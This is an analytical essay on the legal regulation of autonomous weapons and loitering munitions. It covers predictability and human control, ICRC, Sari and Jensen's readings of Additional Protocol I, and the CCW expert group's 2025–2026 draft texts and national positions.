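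A Phalanx crew can rely on a general description of the target when only incoming missiles are in range, because any of them is an acceptable target. A Harpy crew needs to know more, because one matching radar may stand on a bare hill and another beside a block of flats. To predict the damage, the crew would have to find out what surrounds every radar that might transmit, or shrink the search area until it contained only the radar on the hill.

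Less knowledge about the individual target therefore makes force less predictable only when the possible targets or their surroundings differ in ways that matter, and the user can neither learn of those differences nor exclude the worst cases. These conditions are common on land and less common around a warship on the open sea. Bode and Watts have good reason to warn about towns, where there are many possible targets and the surroundings change constantly.

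Weapons are hard to rank by predictability because they can be predictable in different ways. A soldier who lays a mine knows exactly where it will explode, but not when or under which vehicle. A Harpy crew knows fairly well what kind of object the munition will strike, but not where. Which prediction is more useful depends on the danger. The user needs to know where the weapon will strike if there is a school beside the target, and what will set it off if the concern is hitting a bus.

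Not every unpredictable choice by a machine matters. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, quotes a definition under which an autonomous aircraft's overall activity is predictable although its individual actions may not be. Suppose 20 drones attack 20 military lorries on a closed road. It may be impossible to predict which drone will hit which lorry, but the result is the same. If ten buses join the convoy, the drones' choices can lead to very different results, and a forecast that they will destroy 20 vehicles is no longer enough because some of those vehicles could be buses.

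### Uncertainty at launch

Bode and Watts point out that people can launch many loitering munitions without knowing exactly when or where they will strike, but this uncertainty does not always mean a loss of control. IAI's Harop, a relative of the Harpy, carries a camera. According to IAI, it flies to a holding area and circles there until an operator picks a target from the video and orders the attack. The operator can still abort if something changes.

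When a crew launches a Harop, nobody knows what it will hit, because the operator has not yet chosen a target. Launching the munition does not activate it, since it cannot strike until the operator gives the order. Bode and Watts write that people can exercise control when they set the area, redirect the munition, inspect the target and call off the attack. The long flight gives the operator more time to look before choosing than a missile fired straight at a target would.

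They sometimes treat a munition's range in a similar way. Discussing Libya, they say that objects and people within range of the Kargu-2 or the Warmate could become targets. The Kargu-2's 10-kilometre range covers a circle of about 314 square kilometres, and the Warmate's 30-kilometre range covers about 2,827. An operator could send the munition anywhere in its circle, but the location of a strike is unpredictable across that whole area only if the munition searches all of it without anyone approving the target.

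Bode and Watts's stronger argument is that the operator's role could easily disappear. Manufacturers or others appear to describe at least eight of the 24 munitions as having some form of target recognition. Bode and Watts think the munitions they studied have a latent ability to find and strike targets without further human action. If so, a software setting or a rule may be the main thing keeping a person involved, and an army under pressure could change either without buying a new weapon.

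This is a good reason to regulate the settings as well as the hardware, but it does not show that a munition is already out of control when a well-informed operator chooses its target.

### Control without prediction, and prediction without control

The last step of the argument, that less predictable force means less control, is most convincing when nobody can intervene after activation, because the user can then control the weapon only through choices made beforehand. If people can supervise the weapon effectively, they can still control what it hits, even if the commander could not predict at activation what it would find.

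Better prediction does not necessarily give people more control. Suppose a soldier lays a mine on a road to stop enemy tanks. A week later, the enemy has withdrawn and farmers have returned. Anyone who knows about the mine can predict that the next heavy vehicle on the road will almost certainly be a tractor. If the soldier cannot get back to remove the mine or warn the farmers, being able to predict this does not help protect them.

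### Precision and the commander's intention

The American argument works best where people have already chosen the target. Suppose, using invented numbers, that operators lose their video link just before impact in ten drone attacks on moving vehicles. Without tracking software, three drones hit the chosen vehicle and the others explode elsewhere, but with the software seven hit. In such a case, handing the steering to the machine makes force more predictable. The operators could no longer steer anyway, and the strikes match their choices more often.

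The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, describes C-RAM, an automatic system that defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. A speaker at the meeting said that its developers had wanted greater precision as well as faster reactions. The system's computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to set the zones where the gun may fire. Rounds that miss their target destroy themselves. The commander decides when to activate the system and can shut it down.

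The speaker reported no incidents of collateral damage in 11 years. That is encouraging, but it is one speaker's account, and the system operates for limited periods around bases, with good information about nearby aircraft. Another speaker said Israel's Iron Dome, a similar defence, had intercepted almost 90 per cent of its targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

The Trophy system, which protects armoured vehicles, shows how automation can also prevent unnecessary force. Its radar detects incoming rockets and grenades, its computer calculates which will hit the vehicle, and it fires a burst of small metal balls only at those. A crew member could not make that calculation in time, so a system that relied on the crew to make it would have to fire at every threat or at none.

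In all these cases, the commander's intention is easy to describe to a machine, such as hitting a particular vehicle or stopping anything about to hit the base. An intention like "destroy enemy vehicles in this district, unless civilians have taken them" is much harder to describe. Better guidance makes the weapon more likely to hit whatever it has selected, which makes the outcome worse if it has selected a school bus.

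One speaker at the ICRC's meeting suggested that a machine might wait longer than a soldier for signs that a person was a lawful target. This is possible, since designers do not have to program a machine to protect itself. But waiting helps only if the software can recognise the signs when they appear. If it cannot, it will misread a soldier's gesture of surrender however long it waits.

Much of the disagreement also comes from comparing autonomous weapons with different alternatives. Suppose an enemy radar moves among three sites and is equally likely to be at each. No civilians live near the first site, five live near the second and 40 live near the third. A commander who could watch the radar would wait until it reached the first site and strike it there, endangering nobody. A commander who could not find it and shelled all three sites would endanger 45 people. A munition that homed in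 on the radar wherever it transmitted would endanger 15 people on average, though the actual number would be none, five or 40.

The munition is clearly better than shelling all three sites, a comparison that favours the American argument, but worse than having a person watch the radar and choose when to strike, which is closer to what worries Bode and Watts. Shelling the third site might well be unlawful, in which case the realistic alternative to the munition would be to keep looking for the radar or leave it alone.

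## Whether a commander can judge every possible strike in advance

A commander who sends a munition after a radar that moves among three sites must decide whether the attack is lawful before anyone knows which site the munition will hit. The ICRC holds that the commander may activate it only if a strike at any of the three would be lawful. Much of the ICRC's case for new rules depends on this requirement. Some critics reply that nobody can finish the legal checks that early, and others say the law never required a person to make them.

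### From human judgement to strict limits

The ICRC's position paper reasons as follows:

1. People must judge whether each attack is lawful in its particular circumstances, and they cannot hand that judgement to a machine.
2. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes targets without a further human decision.
3. People must therefore make the judgement by the time of activation. It has to cover every strike that might follow, whatever sets it off, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active.
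4. That is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC supports the claim about human judgement by pointing out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, which can apply the law only through people. Some rules, such as the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", also address people directly. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but it wants a person to decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine does its tasks well enough for the attack to be lawful.

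By definition, nobody decides on individual strikes after activation, but an operator who can cancel a strike still has a chance to judge it. The ICRC wants such supervision wherever feasible, in addition to the judgement at activation. Keeping both is prudent because a supervisor may have only a few seconds.

Limits on what a weapon can strike, where and when reduce the number of possible strikes a commander must judge. If any of four kinds of object could set off a weapon, at any of 50 places and in any of six ten-minute periods, there are 1,200 combinations. With one kind of object, five places and one period, there are five. A commander can also judge many combinations at once from a single fact, such as that there is no civilian vessel within 30 kilometres, so keeping civilians away does more than any other limit to make the judgement manageable.

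### When an attack begins

Many rules on the conduct of hostilities apply to an "attack", but Additional Protocol I does not say exactly when an attack starts. This hardly matters with a rifle, because the decision, the shot and the impact happen almost at once. But suppose a commander launches a munition at 8:00 and it strikes an armoured car at 8:40 and a tank at 9:10. Lawyers could count one attack or two, and date them from the launch or from the strikes.

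The ICRC would count two attacks and say that both began at 8:00, when the munition became able to strike without further human action. It argues that people must make the legal assessments and can do so only before that moment. It also cites the CCW's rules on mines as a precedent. Under those rules, several duties that normally apply to attacks apply when a soldier lays a mine, however long the mine takes to explode.

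Oddly, this means that at 8:00 nobody knows how many attacks have begun, and if the munition finds nothing, none has. The position makes more sense as an account of what the commander is responsible for. Because the strikes count separately, the commander cannot use the strike on the tank to excuse a mistake about the armoured car. The commander also cannot argue that the attacks began when no person was deciding anything, since both date from the launch.

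Sari lists several rival views of what counts as an attack and when it begins. Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac (2021) consider whether an attack begins when it puts someone or something in direct danger. That might be when the weapon starts comparing sensor data with its profiles, identifies a possible target, or selects one. They also consider whether an attack begins with the act that sets events in motion, in which case activating a weapon resembles laying a mine. Diego Mauri, another legal scholar, holds that a weapon attacks when it releases force against a selected target. Jonathan Kwik observes that the narrowest reading, which treats every firing as a separate attack, would essentially rule out autonomous weapons.

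The choice depends largely on whether one already accepts that people must make every legal assessment. Anyone who accepts this has to place the start early, while a person can still make the assessment. For anyone else, the main support for the ICRC's choice is the comparison with mines, but states wrote the mine rules for one kind of weapon.

### A warship and a requisitioned lorry

When activating the weapon, the user has to be satisfied that whatever sets it off will be a military objective at the time of the strike. The ICRC thinks this is difficult, if not impossible, unless the targets are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, fighter jets, military radars and warships. Other objects qualify only because of their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples include a hill and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

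Suppose a commander activates two munitions that will each search for 90 minutes. One looks for a type of enemy warship and the other for a model of lorry that the enemy has requisitioned to carry soldiers.

| | Warship | Requisitioned lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is a military objective | It is a warship | It is carrying soldiers to the front |
| What a sensor can measure | Shape, sound and radar signals that few civilian ships share | Shape and engine heat that every lorry of that model shares |
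| What may change in 90 minutes | Usually nothing that affects its status | It may unload and go back to civilian work |
| What the law presumes in case of doubt | No special presumption | That it is civilian |

The commander could be wrong in two ways. The lorry that scouts saw may no longer be carrying soldiers, and another of the same model may never have carried any. Better sensors would do little to prevent either mistake.

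Objects that qualify by purpose, meaning their intended future use, are even harder to judge. A bridge looks the same whether or not a column of tanks will cross it tomorrow, so the attacker has to work out what the enemy intends. The ICRC doubts that anyone can write the relevant clues into a general target profile, because they are subtle and there is no complete list of them. It therefore wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

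The limit would not settle every case, because destroying an object must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Destroying a tank that its crew has abandoned in a village square and cannot recover might offer none. The ICRC says only that the status of objects such as tanks varies less. The limit would also affect some wars much more than others. An army could still send autonomous weapons after an enemy with tanks and radars, but hardly after fighters who travel in pickup trucks taken from civilians.

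### Weighing harm at an unknown place and time

Even a strike on a warship may harm civilians, for example if the ship is moored beside a ferry. The proportionality rule requires the attacker to compare the expected civilian harm with the anticipated military advantage, and the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither with any precision.

In assessing harm, the ICRC counts indirect effects as well as direct ones, however distant or delayed, provided that the attacker could reasonably foresee them. A strike on a radar next to an electrical substation might stop the pumps that supply a district with water, while a strike on the same radar on a bare hill would not.

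The advantage of a strike also changes with time. Destroying a radar that covers the route of an air raid helps the attacker far more before the raid than after it. If a munition circles for hours before it finds the radar, the strike may do the harm the commander expected but bring only a fraction of the advantage.

Because the commander can't assess one particular strike, the ICRC requires every possible strike to comply with the proportionality rule. Suppose a radar is equally likely to be at any of three sites, where a strike would endanger nobody, five people or 40 people, an average of 15. Suppose also that destroying the radar would justify endangering 20 people but not 40, although the law sets no such figure. A commander who relied on the average would launch, but the ICRC's approach forbids this because a strike at the third site would be excessive.

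The rule concerns harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause. A one-in-three chance of endangering 40 people is easy to foresee, and the safe sites do not reduce the danger to people at the third. Both points count against reading the phrase as the average harm, as a critic might. The commander could also leave the third site out of the search area, so that no strike endangered more than five people. The drawback, a one-in-three chance that the munition finds nothing, is fairly small.

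The phrase "all possible strikes" is harder to defend if the chance of a strike at the third site is one in 10,000. Artillery officers lawfully accept a small risk that a shell will go astray. The ICRC qualifies its own standard with references to "reasonably foreseeable" changes and a reasonable degree of certainty about effects. It therefore presumably does not expect commanders to exclude every remote accident, but it does not say how unlikely an accident must be before they can disregard it.

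Weapons that can strike repeatedly raise another difficulty, because destroying all six of an enemy's radars exposes the country to air attack, but destroying only one may achieve little. Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom are among the states that judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong to a single operation with defined limits, such as an attack on an air-defence system. If a weapon searches a district for unrelated vehicles to attack, each strike has to be justifiable on its own.

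The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely controlled drone would let an operator stop a mistaken strike, or would leave time to warn residents, the law may require the attacker to use the drone.

### Verifying one particular object

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, agrees that the user cannot know at activation which object the weapon will strike. He concludes that the user cannot finish verifying the target at that point.

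Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out a duty to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as the specific objects that the force will hit. A commander can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

He supports this reading with court cases. After the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In another case, appeal judges refused to accept that the character of the zones made the attacks there lawful. None of these judgments concerned a weapon that chose its own target, but they show that a general belief about an area is not enough to justify an attack. This is a problem for anyone who activates a weapon based on such a belief.

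Sari divides verification into four tasks. Imagine that an enemy headquarters has moved into a school:

- **Gathering information:** analysts collect drone video and intercepted calls.
- **Assessing its reliability:** they check that the reports are recent and agree with one another.
- **Legal classification:** a commander, with legal advice, concludes that the building is now a military objective.
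- **Confirming the individual target:** just before the strike, the crew makes sure that the building below is that school and not the one in the next street.

Armies usually spread the work of judging strikes over many people and a long time. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's process, drawing on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. Most of the target selection and legal review happens before anyone fires a weapon, and studying a complicated target such as an oil refinery can take months. But commanders can't finish all the checks in advance. Under British guidance, they should keep reviewing their target lists because a headquarters, for example, stops being a military objective once the troops deploy elsewhere.

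### Dividing the work between people and machine

The division depends on the weapon. Sari compares a munition like the Harpy, which attacks radars, with his hypothetical weapon, based on the SPICE-250 guided bomb, that might search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns.

| Task | Harpy-type weapon | SPICE-type weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the library of signals; the weapon detects signals in the area | People prepare the target profiles; the weapon searches the area and detects possible targets |
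| Assessing reliability | People decide how close a match must be; the weapon applies that standard | People set the required confidence; the weapon scores each object |
| Legal classification | People decide in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives | People decide in advance for each type of target |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon, immediately before it dives | The weapon, which also ranks the objects it finds and tracks the chosen one until impact |

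In both cases, people complete the legal classification of the target category, and the weapon confirms that an individual target belongs to it. Sari thinks the Harpy's role is modest because the hostile signal it detects is the same feature that defines the category, and it attacks as soon as it confirms a match.

The SPICE-type weapon does more. It relies on visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so its target identification is only as reliable as the match between the two. It also has to keep tracking the right object from selection to impact. If it could adjust its own profiles or confidence levels, it would begin to take over the legal classification as well.

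This division works because the targets in Sari's examples are military by nature. Once people have decided that self-propelled guns are military objectives, the weapon mostly just has to find one. People could not make the same decision in advance for all requisitioned lorries, because each lorry's status depends on what it is carrying at the time. The weapon would have to classify each lorry as well as find it. Sari's analysis therefore gives some support to the ICRC's proposal to confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature.

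### Activation as the wrong moment

Sari calls activation "the wrong legal moment" for most of an attacker's precautions. Attackers must know the specific targets to estimate civilian harm, choose a method that reduces it, and pick the one of several equally useful targets that would endanger civilians least. If the weapon chooses the target, people cannot complete these duties beforehand.

He sees three ways to comply. The weapon could send what it has found to a person, who would make the judgement, although this would slow the attack. The weapon could make the judgement itself, but almost everyone agrees that present AI cannot weigh proportionality. Or designers could program it to hold fire if it detected any risk of civilian harm. This is technically easier but makes the weapon much less useful, particularly because almost any street contains civilian property that a strike might damage.

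Sari argues that if people must make all the legal judgements, and one of them becomes possible only after activation, no weapon that selects its own targets can be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue that such weapons cannot exercise the discretion the law demands, accept that conclusion. The ICRC does not, because it wants to prohibit only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should give up its claim that machines may never make legal assessments. He also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones. For example, comparing a signal with a library is a technical task, but it is also part of the legal duty of verification.

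The ICRC could answer that a commander can sometimes verify every possible target. Suppose scouts have examined all five vehicles in a closed field and found that each is an enemy tank. The commander doesn't know which one the weapon will hit, but knows that all five are enemy tanks. Sari writes that there is no specific object to classify at activation, yet here there are five. He might reply that the commander has determined a "group of targets", so the weapon would not count as autonomous in this attack under the expert group's June 2026 draft. Whether or not it counts as autonomous, a person has made the judgement in advance. The ICRC's answer would work only for an area small enough to search and closed to other vehicles.

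The ICRC could also reply that the Protocol requires commanders only to do everything feasible to verify that targets are lawful. As Sari himself stresses, the diplomats who negotiated it rejected an absolute duty to ensure this. A commander who had done everything feasible by the time of activation might have met the duty even though no person would confirm the target later. But it may also be feasible to choose a weapon that lets someone confirm the target, so this reply does not protect a commander who could have chosen one.

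Under the Protocol, planners must refrain from deciding to launch an attack that they should expect to cause excessive harm, so the proportionality rule applies to a decision that people make before the weapon is launched. Sari, however, says the rule applies only once someone or something has chosen the actual target. When a SMArt 155 artillery shell selects its target, nobody is deciding anything. The shell cannot refer the choice to a person or weigh civilian harm, and its sensors look for armoured vehicles, not bystanders. If the officer has not seen what is in the field, none of Sari's three ways to comply seems to be available. Taken literally, his view could be stricter than the ICRC's about a weapon that armies already have. A more natural view is that the officer must estimate the harm before firing, and that someone must reassess it later if they can.

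In practice the two positions differ less than they appear to. Sari holds that people remain responsible throughout, and that they must verify the target themselves where they can feasibly do it better than the machine. Someone who activates a weapon that nobody can contact has to judge beforehand whether its software will confirm targets well enough over the whole area and period, which is also a judgement about all the possible strikes.

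The disagreement is over how far good software can substitute for knowledge of the surroundings. Suppose 20 enemy tanks share a valley with 200 civilian vehicles, and a weapon recognises 90 per cent of the tanks it passes and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If it passed every vehicle once and struck each one it identified as a tank, it would hit an average of 18 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles. Sari's reasoning could allow this if people had sound evidence for those figures in that valley, could not feasibly do better themselves, and had dealt with the danger to bystanders. The ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid it because civilians are present.

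In her 2017 study, Brehm asks for more than either. She wants human control over every attack to be continuous, or at least frequent and periodic, within limits that let people notice changes and adjust in time. This avoids Sari's dilemma, because a person can still make judgements after activation. But it would rule out weapons that nobody can contact, except perhaps where the whole attack is over in seconds.

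### Whether the law requires a human judgement at all

A more basic objection is that people need not make these judgments. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds that it requires attackers to complete an analysis but does not require that a human perform it. He would hold attackers to the "best application possible" of the law, even if a machine could apply it better than any person.

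Jensen also relies on disagreement among governments. In 2019 Greece and Germany supported the view that the law requires a degree of human control over selecting and attacking targets. The same year Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said that human control could be a useful means of following the law but should not be "an end in itself". Jensen argues that nobody can claim the law already requires such control when states disagree so widely about it.

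The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" does not resolve the dispute, because the ICRC and Jensen read it differently. The ICRC reads it as confirming that people must make the assessment. Jensen reads it as identifying who is responsible, from junior officers to the high command, including anyone who orders an autonomous weapon into battle. When diplomats negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland complained that the wording might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. The diplomats were arguing about which people should answer for an attack, so their debate offers little guidance on what those people may leave to a machine.

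Sari agrees with Jensen about the text, since a duty can bind a commander without specifying the tools used to fulfil it. He cites Marco Sassòli, an expert on the law of armed conflict, who thinks planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they set the machine's parameters and make sure it has the information it needs.

One counterargument is that the law requires attackers to presume civilian status in case of doubt, and only people can doubt. Sari replies that a weapon satisfies the presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That is a good answer if the confidence score reflects how likely the weapon is to be right. Shaya's vehicle-recognition network made mistakes with high confidence when it was shown vehicles from a different angle than in training, and a weapon with the same fault would fire in cases that should have counted as doubtful.

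The ICRC cites the CCW expert group's 2019 statement that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. A group of 70 states made a similar statement in 2022. But these statements may describe a practical necessity rather than a separate legal duty, and a commander's judgement when activating a weapon might satisfy them. According to Sari, the expert group's chair said in 2026 that human judgement and control were needed to ensure compliance, but did not describe them as an obligation under existing law.

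The critics therefore have the stronger argument about the text, because no rule expressly says that a person must judge each target. But this gives them only limited freedom. Jensen insists that every autonomous weapon must comply with all of Article 57, including the proportionality rule. He would require autonomous weapons to be able to cancel or suspend an attack, although he accepts that nobody can recall a missile or a shell in flight. If no machine can yet weigh civilian harm against military advantage, people still have to do it, even if the law might allow a better machine to.

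### Firing at targets nobody can see

Jensen also argues from ordinary practice. He retells a scenario from a blog post by Merel Ekelhof in which a fighter pilot has to bomb an enemy position in bad weather. The pilot can't see the target properly and does no legal analysis. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already approved the target, and the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Jensen says similar things happen with artillery and most weapons that armies fire beyond the line of sight.

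The scenario shows that the person who releases the weapon doesn't have to be the one who judges the target, and that nobody has to be looking at the target at the time. It doesn't show that a strike can do without that judgement, because analysts, a lawyer and a commander have all considered this particular position, even though the pilot has not. A munition that finds its own target may strike something that nobody in the chain of command has considered.

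Artillery fire into a wood is a closer comparison. Suppose a commander has good reason to believe that enemy troops and vehicles are hiding there, but no one has examined each thing the shells might hit. The commander judges all the possible results in advance, much as the ICRC would require for an autonomous weapon. This is feasible because the wood is small and the shells land within a minute or two of the order, while the information is fresh. A munition that searched 100 square kilometres for an hour and forty minutes would require the same kind of judgement about far more ground, with much older information. In the wood, though, a sensor might help, because a munition that responds only to armoured vehicles could pass over a woodcutter whom the shells would have killed.

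Defensive guns are the hardest case for the view that a person must examine each target. Ekelhof leaves self-defence out of her account because no elaborate targeting process comes before it. When a warship's crew switches on an anti-missile gun, the enemy may not yet have launched the missile that the gun will shoot down. The crew can judge only the type of object and the surroundings, which is enough if nothing but missiles can come within range.

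## How governments would write control and predictability into rules

Most proposals for rules on autonomous weapons have two tiers, banning some of the weapons and setting conditions on using the rest. The United States accepts that structure, but Russia opposes any new prohibitions or restrictions. Governments also disagree about which weapons to ban, how strict the conditions should be, and whether any of the rules should become new law.

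### Bans for some weapons, limits for the rest

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, within limits on area, duration and number of strikes, and away from civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft treaty wording for two of these rules.

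Borrowing from the Mine Ban Treaty, the ICRC would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any weapon whose target profile represents people. That would rule out a sentry gun that fires at human shapes, even inside a fenced zone, but not a munition that targets tanks, even if it kills their crews. It is less clear whether the ban would cover an anti-vehicle mine that a jumping child can set off. The mine is designed for vehicles, but the ban also covers how an army uses a weapon, so laying the mine on a path to a school might violate it.

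The other clause would restrict use "to military objectives by nature", so an army could send a munition to look for radars but not for requisitioned lorries.

Writing for Article 36, Moyes proposes banning target profiles that represent people and any system that people cannot meaningfully control. Users of all other sensor-triggered weapons would have general duties. In 2024, Article 36 added that states should also not permit a "practice in the use of force" without such control. Under that rule, the same munition might be acceptable over a field but not over a city.

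The ICRC would forbid the use of a munition that searches a small area of farmland with a few tractors in it, because civilian objects are present. Moyes would allow it if the commander knew enough about what was there.

### The expert group's draft rules

The 18 December 2025 rolling text by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems combines a few prohibitions with a longer list of things states "should" do. It prohibits using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The ban applies to particular uses, so a munition allowed under this rule in an empty desert could be prohibited in a town.

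Requiring users to limit a weapon's effects as well as anticipate them is stricter than requiring only that the effects be predictable. A user could meet the predictability requirement while knowing that a munition is almost certain to hit some civilian object, without doing anything to limit that effect.

Under the draft, states need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to make the use of these weapons comply with international law. It lists measures for achieving this:

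- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning.
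- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

The limits on targets, area and duration are among the least disputed parts of the draft, since the expert group had agreed to something similar by consensus in a report summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). But the draft sets no numerical limits, so a ten-hour search of 1,000 square kilometres would comply if the state using the weapon considered the effects adequately anticipated. The draft also does not always require supervision, because a munition that nobody can contact satisfies the measure on deactivation if it destroys itself.

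The phrase "military objects" is odd because the legal term is "military objectives". If the drafters meant only military objectives, the restriction would add nothing to existing law. The ICRC treats the clause as an earlier version of its own limit to objectives that are military by nature. The clause was no longer in the text by July 2026, and the ICRC asked states to replace it with a clearer one.

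"Context-appropriate" leaves at least as much room for interpretation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that during the 2025 discussions the group's chair asked whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". If they can, an officer who fires a SMArt 155 after checking the field has exercised control. A commander who approves an hour-long search based on yesterday's photographs may have done so too. The phrase doesn't distinguish between these cases, so any distinction has to come from the listed limits.

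### What the September report left out

The chair circulated another rolling text on 5 June 2026 and a draft report on 7 July, according to UNODA. The group adopted the final report at the end of its last session, in the first days of September. In between, the wording on predictability changed repeatedly:

| Version | What it required |
|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible |
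| December 2025 | No such clause, but effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control |
| July 2026 | The four qualities again, now for how the weapon operates and functions |
| 3 September 2026 | The same clause, with explanations of the terms |
| Final report | None of the four terms; use and anticipated effects that people can understand |

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) quotes the oldest wording and objects to its deletion in December. The ICRC welcomed its return in July. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates on 3 September that some of them did not regard the terms as agreed concepts in humanitarian law. He said he had added explanations to bridge the difference, but the clause was still dropped.

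There was a reasonable case for changing the wording. A ship-defence gun can be safe at sea even if the workings of its neural network are unexplained, and an artillery shell leaves little evidence of why it landed where it did. In September, one delegate pointed out that the words had separate technical meanings, and suggested that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment" and keep its effects lawful (United Nations transcript). This would have kept the requirement but tied it to those purposes.

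The prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit appears to have survived. The chair announced no change to it on 3 September, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) does not list it among the provisions lost. A commander would therefore still need to predict the weapon's effects. But the July clause dealt with the weapon's functions, which developers and testers determine, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also dropped its references to design and development. The remaining duty would fall mainly on the commander, who has the least opportunity to test the software.

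The group also removed a paragraph under which states would not make, buy, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully. The chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the text covers the use of unlawful weapons but does much less to restrict their sale.

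A reference to ethical considerations was also removed. Human Rights Watch adds that the group narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law. The chair later described the requirement of control as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict" (United Nations transcript). That phrase is broader than humanitarian law, because human rights law can also apply during a war. The difference would matter at a checkpoint in occupied territory, where human rights law may permit lethal force only as a last resort.

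The word order also changed, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer comes before both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Without that clarification, a government could argue that a boundary programmed into the weapon was sufficient control.

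Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Austria and Human Rights Watch both still considered the report a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Why some governments reject a common standard

Türkiye joined the consensus in September only after stating its interpretation of the text for the record. In its view, the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon (United Nations transcript). It reads "must" as referring to each state's existing obligations. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading it could accept the same sentence as Austria but have fewer obligations under it.

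Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but insists that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. It told the conference's preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the weapons could reduce harm. In a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, Russia argued that the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

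China supports developing rules by consensus within the CCW. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, no human intervenes during the whole task, nobody can stop them, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover hardly any weapon an army would want, and a developer could avoid it by adding an off switch.

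The United States resists a treaty but has a detailed policy of its own. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks do not need this approval, provided they fire only at objects, not people.

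| Weapon and use | ICRC proposal | December 2025 draft | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised anti-missile gun on the open sea | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without senior approval |
| Munition searching farmland for tanks, with some tractors about | Forbidden | Allowed if users can anticipate and limit the effects | Needs senior approval |
| Munition searching for requisitioned lorries | Forbidden | Depends on what "military objects" means | Needs senior approval |
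| Sentry gun that fires at people in a fenced zone | Forbidden | Discouraged, since people are not objects | Needs senior approval |

The American directive sets stricter testing requirements than the September report, so the United States has little reason to object to the substance of such duties. It objects to making them legal obligations to other countries. In September it told the expert group that the text had to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. Jurist reports that it favoured voluntary norms at the November conference.

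One government can adopt a national directive without waiting for 127 others, but it can also rewrite that directive alone. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from August 2026, quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and argues that both the United States and China are abandoning initiatives to restrain military AI. A speech does not change a directive, but other states have some reason to doubt that such a policy will last. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024.

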